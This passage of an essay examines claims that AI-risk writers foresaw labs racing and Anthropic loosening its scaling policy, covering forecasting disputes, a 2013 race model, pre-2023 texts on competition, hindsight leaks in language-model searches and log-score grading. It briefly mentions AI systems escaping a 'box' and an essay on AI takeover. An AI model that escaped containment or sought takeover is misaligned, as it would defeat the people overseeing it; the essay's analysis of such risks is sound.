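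Mowshowitz's post quoted better evidence, an older written exchange about Anthropic's first RSP. A critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. The exchange documents at least one such complaint and its dismissal by an Anthropic employee, but the stricter request remains unanswered because the critic neither proposed better criteria nor predicted how the existing ones would fail.

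People also disagree about what Hubinger's reply shows, even though they can read exactly what he wrote. Habryka takes it as evidence that staff presented the RSP as a firm promise. Hubinger says he meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas agrees with Habryka about the general pattern but thinks this comment is a bad example of it.

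### Samin's warning of November 2025

The sceptic contrasted Yudkowsky with Mikhail Samin, who published *Anthropic is untrustworthy* on LessWrong on 29 November 2025, almost three months before version 3.0. Samin argued that Anthropic's leaders had misled people, had lobbied to weaken regulation, and had taken contradictory positions that kept shifting in OpenAI's direction. He also thought the company's governance was unlikely to hold up under real pressure. The sceptic thought this gave Samin very good standing to say "I told you so".

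Samin does have better standing than someone who wrote nothing down. Anybody can read what he wrote, and he risked looking unfair if Anthropic went on to keep its promises at great sacrifice. Some readers did think the post unfair. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that "untrustworthy" was too coarse a word, because Samin had not said whether he was comparing Anthropic with other labs, with companies in general or with some fixed standard. Another reader defended the post for sticking to statements Anthropic had made and then gone against.

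Ngo's objection matters when one treats the post as a forecast. An untrustworthy company is more likely to break its promises, but one can't predict from that alone which promise it will break, or when. The full title begins "Unless its governance changes", so the warning was also conditional. The post deserves credit as a public, dated expression of distrust that later events supported.

Samin's warning also came too late to show much about what he or anyone else expected in 2023, though it is good evidence of what he expected in late 2025. He published it after two years of evidence about how Anthropic behaved, when the old policy was already being replaced. According to Thomas, Anthropic staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, and drafts close to the final text had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Outsiders could not see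 the drafts, and Samin may have known nothing of this.

### Gloor, Sotala and the commercial release of AI

The other dispute began with a claim that nobody had foreseen a development. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor listed things he felt he could have seen coming in the COVID-19 pandemic and in AI, though he allowed that this feeling might be hindsight bias. One was the way companies released AI. People who discussed AI risk early on spent much time on "boxing" (keeping a dangerous system cut off from the internet) and on how the system might escape. In practice, companies connected their systems to the internet themselves.

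Gloor wrote that, to his knowledge, no one had highlighted a scenario in which this happened gradually. In his version, companies release increasingly helpful tools for profit while safety-minded groups set up tests. But nobody manages to create the political means to make a failed test slow a lab down, so releasing models stays the default. By "highlighting" he meant describing the scenario in enough detail to single it out as possible and giving it more than a trivial probability, not forecasting it with confidence. He also thought it might be unfair to expect this of people before about 2019, when the methods behind today's language models were still unproven.

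Kaj Sotala, a researcher who had written about AI risk for years, replied that he felt he had always had something like this as one of his default scenarios. He cited a 2015 paper with Roman Yampolskiy and his own 2018 book chapter. He also distinctly remembered asking in online comments why anyone bothered with arguments about AI escaping its box, when financial incentives would make its release inevitable. He could not remember whether he had written this on LessWrong, Facebook or Twitter, and none of them had a good way to search his old comments.

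The table separates what Sotala attributed to the two texts from what depends on his memory.

| Part of the claim | The texts of 2015 and 2018 | What memory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Companies have financial reasons to deploy ever more capable systems | Both discuss this, up to the point where the systems become generally intelligent | Nothing needed |
| Boxing matters less than people thought | The 2015 paper gives it limited but possibly some value. A diagram in the 2018 chapter shows escape as one route among several | That release was inevitable and made the whole argument irrelevant |
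| Regulating such systems would be difficult | The 2015 paper discusses this | Nothing needed |
| Models go out by default despite safety tests | Sotala says his version lacked the part about release culture | Nothing claimed |
| This was one of his default scenarios | The texts show that he took the idea seriously | That he "always" gave it this standing |

The texts are enough to answer Gloor, because one counterexample disproves a claim that nobody highlighted something. He had also marked his claim as uncertain with a question mark. Sotala volunteered that his scenario had missed an important part, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

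Sotala remembers making a stronger claim than the one in the texts. He recalls "irrelevant" where the published wording was "limited value", and a default scenario where the texts presented an argument. Hindsight bias would strengthen a recollection in this way. But people are also blunter in comments than in academic papers, so Sotala may well have written exactly what he remembers. A reader can credit him with the published argument and leave open whether he made the remembered comments until somebody finds them.

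Another reader joked that Sotala was to blame for their mistake because he had hidden the idea in chapter 22 of a book. Sotala replied that he had also posted the chapter online. An obscure text shows what its author thought as well as a famous one does, but it is much weaker evidence that "everyone knew", a larger claim that people often make when they speak for the whole field.

Even Sotala's published argument is not quite a prediction of racing, because a company with no competitors could release a powerful system for the revenue.

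Another commenter on Gloor's post thought that the field had failed to stress how mediocre early AI would be when companies put it to use. They linked to a related comment from 2020 and remembered seeing the idea much earlier. Here too, the link shows that someone had the idea by 2020, but only the commenter's memory supports an earlier date.

### An earlier argument over track records

The sceptic in 2026 treated Yudkowsky's claim as part of a long-term pattern and cited a LessWrong post, *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022). Jotto999 compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps predicting trouble, declines to say when, and takes credit each time the market falls. Jotto999 argued that people who want prestige as forecasters must register their forecasts in advance, word them clearly enough that others will agree on whether the event happened,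 attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck and cherry-picking.

The immediate trigger came in April and May 2022, when users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores probability forecasts, brought forward their estimates of when a limited form of general AI would arrive. Yudkowsky mocked them for being slow to see what he had already seen, but he had not submitted a forecast himself. Jotto999 did credit him for betting on AI with the economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

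Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky had never claimed a great track record. Kokotajlo said Yudkowsky had claimed to understand the subject better than the people on Metaculus, which someone can believe, perhaps rightly, without any track record. Jotto999 accepted the point about wording and replaced "claimed" with "implied".

Yudkowsky defended himself by saying that on 18 April he had wondered publicly what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three years. He said this implied that the forecast would move again, and within a month it had moved by about the same amount in the same direction. He counted this as a successful advance prediction. Eli Tyre answered that if the forecast had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten it.

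A commenter called artifex added that a five-year shortening at some point in three years was likely anyway, because the forecast moved around so much. The Metaculus estimate did later move in both directions, from June 2036 in July 2022 to July 2043 that September, and later back to March 2038.

Yudkowsky had also said that events had turned out closer to his views than to those of the economist Robin Hanson, with whom he had debated in 2008 whether AI progress would suddenly explode. Christiano agreed overall, but thought that Yudkowsky's picture of a small team taking over the world looked worse now that leading AI projects cost billions. Zack Davis found a specific prediction that Hanson got wrong, that AI would learn to use a hand-built database of facts well before it could use ordinary human writing. But he warned that deciding afterwards whose worldview was "less surprised" is too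 subjective to count as a track record. The two sides still disagreed about whose predictions had been better, even though they had a complete transcript of the debate.

In a reply based only on memory, RHollerith recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress towards general AI. RHollerith had never written this down before and did not claim to have the exact words. The conversation may well have happened, since RHollerith gave the month and the host. Jotto999 replied that readers could learn essentially nothing from the account, because nobody could score "a sign of real progress". Even a perfect recording would not help much, because the remark was about what a victory would mean, not whether it would happen.

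Elizabeth van Nostrand made the best general objection to Jotto999. Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, posted her comments with his endorsement. She argued that precise forecasting works for only a small subset of questions, often not the most important ones, and that people can have valuable models of the world without being good at it. But she granted that precise forecasts are much harder to fake, and that people shouldn't get credit for vague predictions that happen to fit.

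Jotto999's four requirements are sensible for judging whether somebody is a skilled forecaster, but too demanding for judging whether somebody expected a particular event. One clear sentence from 2023 saying that Anthropic would probably drop its pause commitment under competitive pressure would show that its writer expected this, though not that the writer is usually right. Yudkowsky's request in 2026 involved both questions, since he wanted readers to trust his cynicism more in general because of one case, the RSP. To judge whether they should, readers would also need to know about his failures.

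Critics who look for failures also have to explain how they chose them. Ben Garfinkel, who gathered some of Yudkowsky's past predictions in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, later wrote that how he had found his examples was relevant to how representative they were. He had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and came away thinking that the record was worse than he had realised. Disclosing this lets readers allow for selection, and people who collect somebody's successes could do the same. In a later review of Jotto999's post, David Manheim thought it focused far too much on Yudkowsky, because very few people in the community had a significant forecasting record.

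### Matthews's claim for a whole group

Dylan Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), gives credit to a whole community. He attended an effective altruism conference as a journalist in 2015, was surprised by how much people there talked about AI risk, and wrote a critical article for Vox. He now says he was plainly wrong, and that he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI over a decade ago "much, much more". He has since gone to work for a foundation with roots in the same movement, but the mistake he admits is in print, so his account of his earlier views is easy to check.

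The group's membership is harder to establish. The people Matthews names from the 2015 conference are Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, Amanda Askell, who shaped Claude's personality, and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research. He says he doesn't remember everyone he met. People who later became prominent are easier to remember, and they are also the people whose bet on AI succeeded. An attendee who expected something different and left the field would probably not appear in the essay.

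Matthews concedes that the people he names disagreed with one another, and that Askell and Shlegeris had not yet moved to full-time AI safety work in 2015. He writes that they were all open to the idea that AI might become hugely important and would probably improve quickly. Only the expectation of quick improvement could have turned out wrong, though being open to the possibility that AI would become important was clearly wiser than the dismissal Matthews now regrets.

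Matthews's other examples are closer to real forecasts. He reports that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025, except that they greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews puts the likely figure at $650 to 700 billion. Readers can check such numbers, but these forecasters are not the three people Matthews met in 2015, and their success reflects well on the community only if one already counts them all as members.

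Matthews himself mentions the Extropians, a futurist movement of the 1990s, as a case where similar speculation went badly wrong. Several early writers on AI risk took part in their discussions. Including the Extropians makes the group's record longer and less flattering.

None of the successes Matthews lists is a prediction that labs would weaken their precautions because of rivals, and his community was divided on that question. Some members built Anthropic and wrote or defended the RSP, while others thought competition would weaken the promise. After version 3.0, Sam Bowman of Anthropic wrote that the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by then. Bensinger, who had spent years alongside Yudkowsky, wrote that he might have predicted Anthropic and OpenAI better if he had assumed more of their people were prone to rationalising broken promises. A community member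 who says in 2026 that "we" always expected the labs to race leaves out Bowman and Bensinger.

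## What was written about racing before 2023

People who worry about AI risk were writing about races between developers more than twelve years before Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause. But someone can write about a race without forecasting one, by warning that it could happen, working out what would follow if it did, or assuming it to study something else.

Anthropic did not exist until 2021, and before 2023 it had not made the promise it later withdrew, so nobody writing before then could have predicted the withdrawal. At most, they could have predicted that leading developers would race.

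### The 2013 model

In October 2013, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman) set out a mathematical model of a race to build the first AI. All three worked with the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied large-scale risks.

The model has *n* teams. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer of them.

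The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster that hurts every team. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

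The maximum skill level, *µ*, determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while skill can add up to ten, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. If *µ* is 0.5, dropping all precautions outweighs any difference in skill.

Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount *ε*:

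- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

The teams settle at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where the gain and the loss are equal. If *µ* is at least *en*, they choose total safety. With two teams, full enmity and *µ* = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each takes a fifth of the possible precautions and the chance rises to 80%.

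The other two cases give the teams more information. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team bases its precautions only on its lead over the runner-up, taking as many as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own. The table shows the probability of disaster that the paper's formulas give for a race in which *µ* = 2.

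| What the teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In this example, the risk increases with more teams, more enmity and more information. The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and they found exceptions to two of these patterns. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can make the race safer. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to about 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five is rarely weak. When both skill and enmity matter little, public information can also be safer than private information.

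The later paper *Information Hazards in AI Races* further qualifies the result about information. A developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, and one that learns it is far behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk.

### Why the model does not predict a race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed in their model that teams were racing to build AI, that the first AI would be extremely powerful, that only the winner's AI would matter, and that precautions always slowed development. They then calculated how much safety the teams would give up, but did not estimate how likely real companies were to behave like those teams.

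The zeros in the table include a case where two teams hate each other but know nothing about anyone's capability, and both take every precaution. The same model gives reckless teams or perfectly careful ones, depending on quantities that nobody had measured for real AI developers in 2013.

Armstrong and colleagues also suggested that teams could avoid a dangerous race by building trust, sharing technology, merging, or agreeing to take more precautions than they would in equilibrium. This advice would make little sense if they had thought such a race was inevitable.

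Someone who cites the paper in 2026 can fairly say that researchers understood by 2013 how rivalry could weaken precautions. To show that they personally expected this from the labs, that person would also need a record of having thought the paper's assumptions applied to the labs. A more recent model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is also conditional. Its firms race towards general AI even at an expected loss, but only once the market exceeds a critical size.

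### From *Superintelligence* to the OpenAI Charter

Nick Bostrom, who developed the 2013 model with two co-authors, discussed it again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Two summaries of the passage differ on how likely he said a race dynamic was. *Superintelligence 28*, a March 2015 post for an online reading group, says there "might be" one if several projects are close and the first will gain a lot. An anonymous 2020 blog summary says one is "highly likely".

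Bostrom's own claim was stronger than the 2015 summary suggests and weaker than the 2020 summary suggests. He wrote that at least some race dynamic seemed likely, and that a severe one was possible. He used "race dynamic" to mean a situation in which one project fears that another will overtake it, and he measured severity by how far competitors put speed before safety. So he did forecast a race, without giving a numerical probability or a date, but he treated a severe loss of safety only as a possibility.

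The reading-group post also contains comments by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who later worked at OpenAI. He wrote that arms races are everywhere in a capitalist economy and that "AI is already in one". Someone looking for early believers in a race could easily stop at this statement about 2015, but Brundage went on to doubt that the simple model fitted reality. He thought that many researchers might care about safety and that customers might reward ethical companies, so the better AI firms could invest a lot in safety out of self-interest. One reader replied that Brundage should concentrate on cases where incentives work against safety, because effort makes a difference there. That may be good advice on what to work on, but it is not evidence of how common such cases are.

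Several texts from 2017 are about avoiding a race. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, from a conference at Asilomar, California, include one headed "Race Avoidance", under which teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. People adopt norms like this against things they consider possible, whether or not they consider them likely. In July the Future of Life Institute (2017) quoted Patrick Lin, a professor at California Polytechnic State University, who hoped that a culture of cooperation would speed up research and help avoid a race. The next month Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, wrote that AI builders had plenty of incentive to race to be first. She was describing an incentive, and companies sometimes resist incentives or have opposing ones.

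In the same year, Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considered what would happen if developers published more of their code and ideas. He warned that openness "could exacerbate a racing dynamic", because competitors would be closer together and might accept more risk to move faster. The leader might then have to forgo any safety method that caused a delay. Because this warning is about the effect of a policy, someone could agree with it entirely and still expect little racing, for example because they expected labs to become secretive.

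*Avoiding the Precipice* (2017), a post by the Prague AI company GoodAI, came closer to describing what was already happening. GoodAI wrote that "the extreme competition is real" and that it affected whether researchers worked at research institutions or private companies. This is evidence of rivalry for staff but not of weaker precautions. In a follow-up on a workshop about preventing a race, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote that their main objective was to find a solution, though they allowed that they might find only partial proposals.

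In its April 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI said it was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a competitive race without time for adequate precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. OpenAI did not give a probability for a race in this passage.

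The Charter can support opposite expectations. A trusting reader in 2018 could have expected OpenAI to step aside for a careful rival that was clearly ahead. A cynical reader could have expected it to race, because OpenAI wrote in the next paragraph that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective. Both could quote the Charter accurately, so quoting it doesn't show what someone expected.

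Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discussed the issue at greater length in a 2019 paper for OpenAI. They argued that customers, liability and regulation give companies incentives to develop AI responsibly, but that competition can weaken these incentives. If most companies would prefer a safer outcome, they face a collective action problem, which they are more likely to solve when they trust one another and share the gains. In its summary, OpenAI said that developers cooperate by taking suitable precautions, "not by ceasing to compete". Regulation could help, as it has with airlines, though regulators might struggle because AI changes quickly and they know much less about it than developers do.

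In 2026, Anthropic cited the same kind of collective action problem to explain why it had dropped its promise. So the 2019 paper correctly identified the pressure Anthropic later described. But the paper was about how companies could resist that pressure, and it gave no figure for how likely they were to fail.

### The texts of 2022

Several stronger statements appeared in 2022. In *AGI Ruin*, published that June, Yudkowsky wrote that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because the hardware is everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. He wrote that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. This prediction is unhedged and gives a number of years, but it is about how quickly a capability spreads, which would threaten the world even if no lab dropped a precaution because of a rival. It therefore supports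 the claim that Yudkowsky was pessimistic about restraint before the first RSP, but not the claim that he predicted what Anthropic would do.

In July Ajeya Cotra published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. One of her premises was the "racing forward" assumption, that AI companies would aggressively train the most powerful models they could, without pausing before the models could defeat humanity. She stated this as an assumption so that she could ask what would follow from it. Calling it an assumption doesn't show how likely she thought it was, though people often assume things they think fairly likely.

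Two essays from December 2022 treated a race as a problem that people might still manage. In *Racing through a minefield*, Karnofsky compared AI developers to people crossing a minefield, each trying to stay ahead although anyone who steps on a mine can harm them all. He weighed caution against the danger that less careful developers would get there first. More than three years later, he gave a similar reason for rewriting Anthropic's policy. The essay shows that he understood the pressure well before he led the rewrite, but it doesn't show that he expected Anthropic to give way to it.

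Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people had dismissed restraint too quickly. She questioned whether AI was an arms race, since the winner might build a machine that kills everyone, including its makers. An undated post on the AI Impacts blog distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that really form a race. If someone wants to risk other people's lives to win a chess championship, it matters whether they are actually in one. The distinction also applies to claims of foresight, because a person may have correctly predicted that labs would act as if they were in a race but wrongly believed that the labs' circumstances forced them to.

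Other relevant writings from before 2023 include Sotala's two texts on the financial reasons for releasing AI, Joe Carlsmith's published probabilities and Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario. The table lists the main passages that contain no numerical forecasts of racing.

| Date | Text | Actors named | Conduct named | Strength, and likelihood given for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Armstrong and colleagues | Unnamed teams | Cutting safety to win | Conditional model; none |
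| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Unnamed projects | Fear of being overtaken; speed before safety | Forecast in words; some race "likely", a severe one "possible" |
| March 2015 | Brundage, in *Superintelligence 28* | Firms and states | An arms race already under way | Statement about the present, with doubts about the model; none |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Teams developing AI | Cutting corners on safety | Norm; none |
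| 2017 | Bostrom on openness | Competing developers | Accepting more risk to go faster | Warning; "could" |
| August 2017 | Conn | AI builders | Racing to be first | Statement about incentives; none |
| September 2017 | GoodAI | Research institutions and companies | Competing for researchers | Statement about the present; none |
| April 2018 | OpenAI, in the Charter | OpenAI and unnamed projects | A late race without time for precautions | Warning, with a promise to help a rival; none |
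| 2019 | Askell, Brundage and Hadfield | AI companies | Less responsible development | Conditional analysis; none |
| June 2022 | Yudkowsky | The leading developer and five others | Gaining a dangerous capability within two years | Forecast of a spread in capability; none |
| July 2022 | Cotra | AI companies | Training ever stronger models without pausing | Assumption; none |
| December 2022 | Karnofsky | Careful and careless developers | Moving fast to stay ahead | Conditional analysis; none |
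| December 2022 | Grace | AI developers and those who might slow them | Treating AI as an arms race | Argument against inevitability; none |

Only Bostrom's 2014 passage explicitly forecasts a race, and he didn't give a date or name any companies. The table is strong evidence that people in this field had long taken the possibility of racing seriously, but much weaker evidence that they generally expected it. Several of the writers were explaining how to prevent it.

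### How to search old writings fairly

Anyone who searches for foresight after the event already knows which passages will look impressive. The best protection is to write down the question before opening any document, for example, "Before 2023, did this person write that leading AI developers would probably weaken their precautions because of rivals?" Without a fixed question, a searcher may find a remark about competition for staff, like GoodAI's, and count it as a prediction of racing.

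A search for "race", "arms race" and "competitive pressure" will mostly find writing by people who worried about races, so the searcher should spend similar effort on "cooperation", "coordination", "merge" and "slow down". The searcher should also read the rest of any document that contains a promising sentence. For example, Brundage's confident remark about an arms race is in the same paragraph as his reasons for expecting firms to invest in safety. Publishing the number of documents searched also helps, since three good quotations mean more if they come from ten essays than from a thousand.

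Old pages also change or disappear. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside for another project. Somebody who read only the new principles might conclude that OpenAI had never made the promise. The Internet Archive's dated copies can show that a sentence was public by a certain day, but not that it was absent before then, because the archive may not have saved the page earlier. Copies on other sites can also help. For example, the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab reproduces the principle on race avoidance in the same words as the Future of Life Institute.

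Anyone searching this literature should find the earliest version of a text as well as the most official one. A library record dates the journal version of *Racing to the precipice* to 2016, but the technical report came out in October 2013. Using the later date would understate the paper's foresight by nearly three years.

Failing to find a passage predicting a race is weak evidence that someone didn't expect one. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone who expected racing had a 40% chance of leaving a passage that a searcher could find, and someone who didn't had a 5% chance of leaving a similar one. A reader who starts at 50% should move to about 89% after finding such a passage, but only to about 39% after a failed search. A failed search would be stronger evidence for someone who writes as much as Yudkowsky does.

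### Using language models that already know the outcome

Language models can process far more old text than a person can read, and the sceptic who looked for Yudkowsky's early criticism of the RSP used AI search tools. But a recent model's training data may include accounts of how the labs behaved. Those accounts could bias its answer when someone asks whether a 2017 essay predicted racing, much as people in Fischhoff's experiments couldn't fully set aside an outcome they had read.

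In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) had language models play the staff of an imaginary company in nine periods from 1990 to 2040. In each period, the company received a briefing dated to the start of that period and decided what to build. For the six historical periods, the same model that had played the staff then judged the decision against what happened. One of its scores measured how well the company had avoided using later knowledge.

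Across four runs, the overall scores tended to rise from period to period while the score for avoiding hindsight fell, with a correlation of −0.58 between the two. The company may have learned from experience, or the models may simply have remembered recent history better. Ghosh concluded that it was impossible to tell from the scores which explanation was right. This difficulty is real, although the evidence is limited because there were only four runs and the later ones had probably been exposed to material from the first.

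Ghosh's most useful finding for archive searches is that hindsight can influence which facts get chosen. In one run, the briefing for 1990 highlighted the 1989 proposal at the physics laboratory CERN that led to the World Wide Web. The proposal predated 1990, so including it broke no rule, but hardly anyone preparing a briefing in 1990 would have known to single it out. A collection of pre-2023 passages about racing can mislead in the same way, even if every quotation is accurate and correctly dated.

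In one run, the system also listed dissenting voices for each of the first eight periods that later events had vindicated. Nobody had counted the dissenters who were wrong, so the list doesn't show how often dissenters were right. People can bring in hindsight too. After a technical fault, a human operator wrote the company's decision for January 2020 and included a warning sign that fits GPT-3, which OpenAI released five months later.

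Restricting a search to old pages helps keep out later information, but not completely. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that was tested on questions whose answers were already known. In one example, a system must forecast Alphabet's share price using only news from before July 2024. A harmless-looking search can return a page that states the later price, because websites update old articles and search services misjudge their dates.

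Alur and colleagues used a second model to look for such leaks and checked 502 of its decisions by hand. It had flagged 81 results, of which only 16 were real leaks, and had missed another 9. They estimated that about 1.65% of all search results contained later knowledge. Removing every flagged result barely changed the system's Brier score (a measure of forecasting error in which lower is better), which went from 0.1159 to 0.1161.

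That is reassuring for an average over many questions, but less so for a question about one person. If a model is searching for the one sentence in which somebody predicted racing, a single misdated page can determine the answer.

Models may also struggle to identify the right passage. Fettach and De Bie (2026), in *BAIT*, asked six models to find passages in 50 news articles that could trigger nine cognitive biases in readers, including hindsight bias. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.22 at locating the passages, compared with 0.50 between two trained people. For hindsight bias, the two people scored only 0.33 on the exact location, although they usually agreed on which articles contained it. The models often relied on wording typical of a bias, so they marked many passages that did not meet its definition. A model looking for predictions of racing could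 similarly mistake the heading "Race Avoidance" for one.

A searcher can still use a model to find candidate passages, as long as the model supplies the exact words and a date and a person opens the original. To rate how strong the passages are, the searcher could replace company names with invented ones and have a second model do the rating. Ghosh proposes testing systems on entirely fictional history, and Fischhoff's method of giving some readers a false outcome could be adapted for this. The searcher would write passages about an invented technology, tell the model in half the trials that the technology's makers raced and in the other half that they cooperated, and compare the ratings. If the model rates the same passage as more prescient when it matches the stated outcome, the model's ratings of real authors are not very reliable either.

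## When a dated prediction is too vague to count

A text can be genuine, early and about the right companies, and still be too vague to show that its author foresaw anything. For example, "AI companies will face hard choices about safety" would have come true whatever the companies did. A prediction counts as foresight only if what happened was more probable under it than under rival views.

### How to measure the credit

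The likelihood ratio compares two views on a single event. If *E* is the event, *A* is the author's view and *B* is a rival view, then

LR = P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)

where P(*E* | *A*) means the probability of *E* if *A* is right. Suppose one person gave a price war between two airlines an 80% chance and another gave it 40%. If the price war happens, the ratio is 2 and the first person's view gains. If both gave it 80%, the ratio is 1. Both were right to expect it, but neither showed more foresight than the other.

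The log score grades one forecaster at a time:

*S* = ln *p*

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened, and ln is the natural logarithm. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. All other scores are negative, and scores closer to zero are better. A probability of 50% scores −0.69, 10% scores −2.30, and 0% scores minus infinity. Subtracting one forecaster's log score from another's gives the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, so both measures always give the same ranking.

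The log score also discourages bluffing. Somebody who believes 60% but announces 90% to look bold should expect to average −0.98, compared with −0.67 if they announced 60%.

### A worked example

In this invented example, three people forecast in 2023 how AI labs will behave over the next few years. Ana is a pessimist, Ben has no idea, and Carla expects something in between.

| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Carla |
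|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained racing | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Racing with published safety policies and occasional pauses | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Cooperation | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| One lab far ahead of the rest | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| **Log score if the second outcome occurs** | −1.61 | −1.39 | −0.36 |
| **Log score if the first two outcomes count as one** | −0.22 | −0.69 | −0.22 |

If the second outcome occurs, Ana does worst, although she most expected unrestrained racing. She gave that outcome a probability of 0.2, while Ben, who divided his probability equally, gave it 0.25. The likelihood ratio between Ana and Ben is therefore 0.8, so a reader who had trusted them equally should now put the chance that Ana has the better view at about 44%.

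Now suppose Ana says that she predicted "racing" and that racing happened, which merges the first two outcomes. She gave the merged outcome 0.8 and Ben gave it 0.5, so the ratio becomes 1.6 and the same reader should move to about 62% in her favour. Ana also scores the same as Carla, who described what happened much more accurately.

Either way of dividing up the outcomes can be reasonable. The broad category is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the labs will compete. But someone deciding in 2023 whether published safety policies were worth working on needed to know which kind of racing to expect, and Ana's forecast would have misled them. It is unfair for Ana to choose the broad category after the event, when she already knows that it helps her.

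"Competition will strain safety" can't be scored because it seems to fit all four outcomes. It fits both kinds of racing, and it also fits cooperation, since the strain could have led the labs to cooperate. If one lab gets far ahead, it may have strained its safety work to get there. On this reading, Ana, Ben and Carla would all have given the prediction a probability of 1, so it can't distinguish their forecasts. The intended meaning may have been narrower, but the wording doesn't specify which outcomes to exclude.

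### What people mean by "likely"

Many old texts give a probability in words, and readers differ over what the words mean. In 1951, CIA analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official had asked him what odds this meant. Kent said about 65%, which startled the official because he and his staff had assumed a much lower figure. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. He published the story 13 years later, so the exact figures may be inaccurate.

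If the event happens, a forecast of 20% scores −1.61 and a forecast of 80% scores −0.22. A grader who chooses between those two readings of "a serious possibility" therefore largely decides whether the analysts did well. A forecaster who uses such a phrase can also choose the high reading if the event happens and the low one if it doesn't.

Defining probability words only partly prevents people from misreading them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes numerical definitions of terms such as "likely". Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012), in *Effective communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, found that members of the public still read these terms as closer to even odds than the panel intended, and that their readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change. If the same is true of AI, a person who already thinks the labs are reckless will read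 an old "likely" differently from a person who trusts them. Medicine has a similar problem. Gwern Branwen's *‘forecasting’ directory* lists a 2022 paper by Harris and colleagues, *An Appropriate Verbal Probability Lexicon for Communicating Surgical Risks Is unlikely to Exist*.

Words for amount or frequency can also make a dated prediction hard to judge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about what would be "common" or "typical" by a certain year. One reader of Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) thought Kurzweil called a product common as soon as people could buy it, even if few did, whereas the reader used the word for things that people would not be surprised to see.

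### Attempts to grade old predictions

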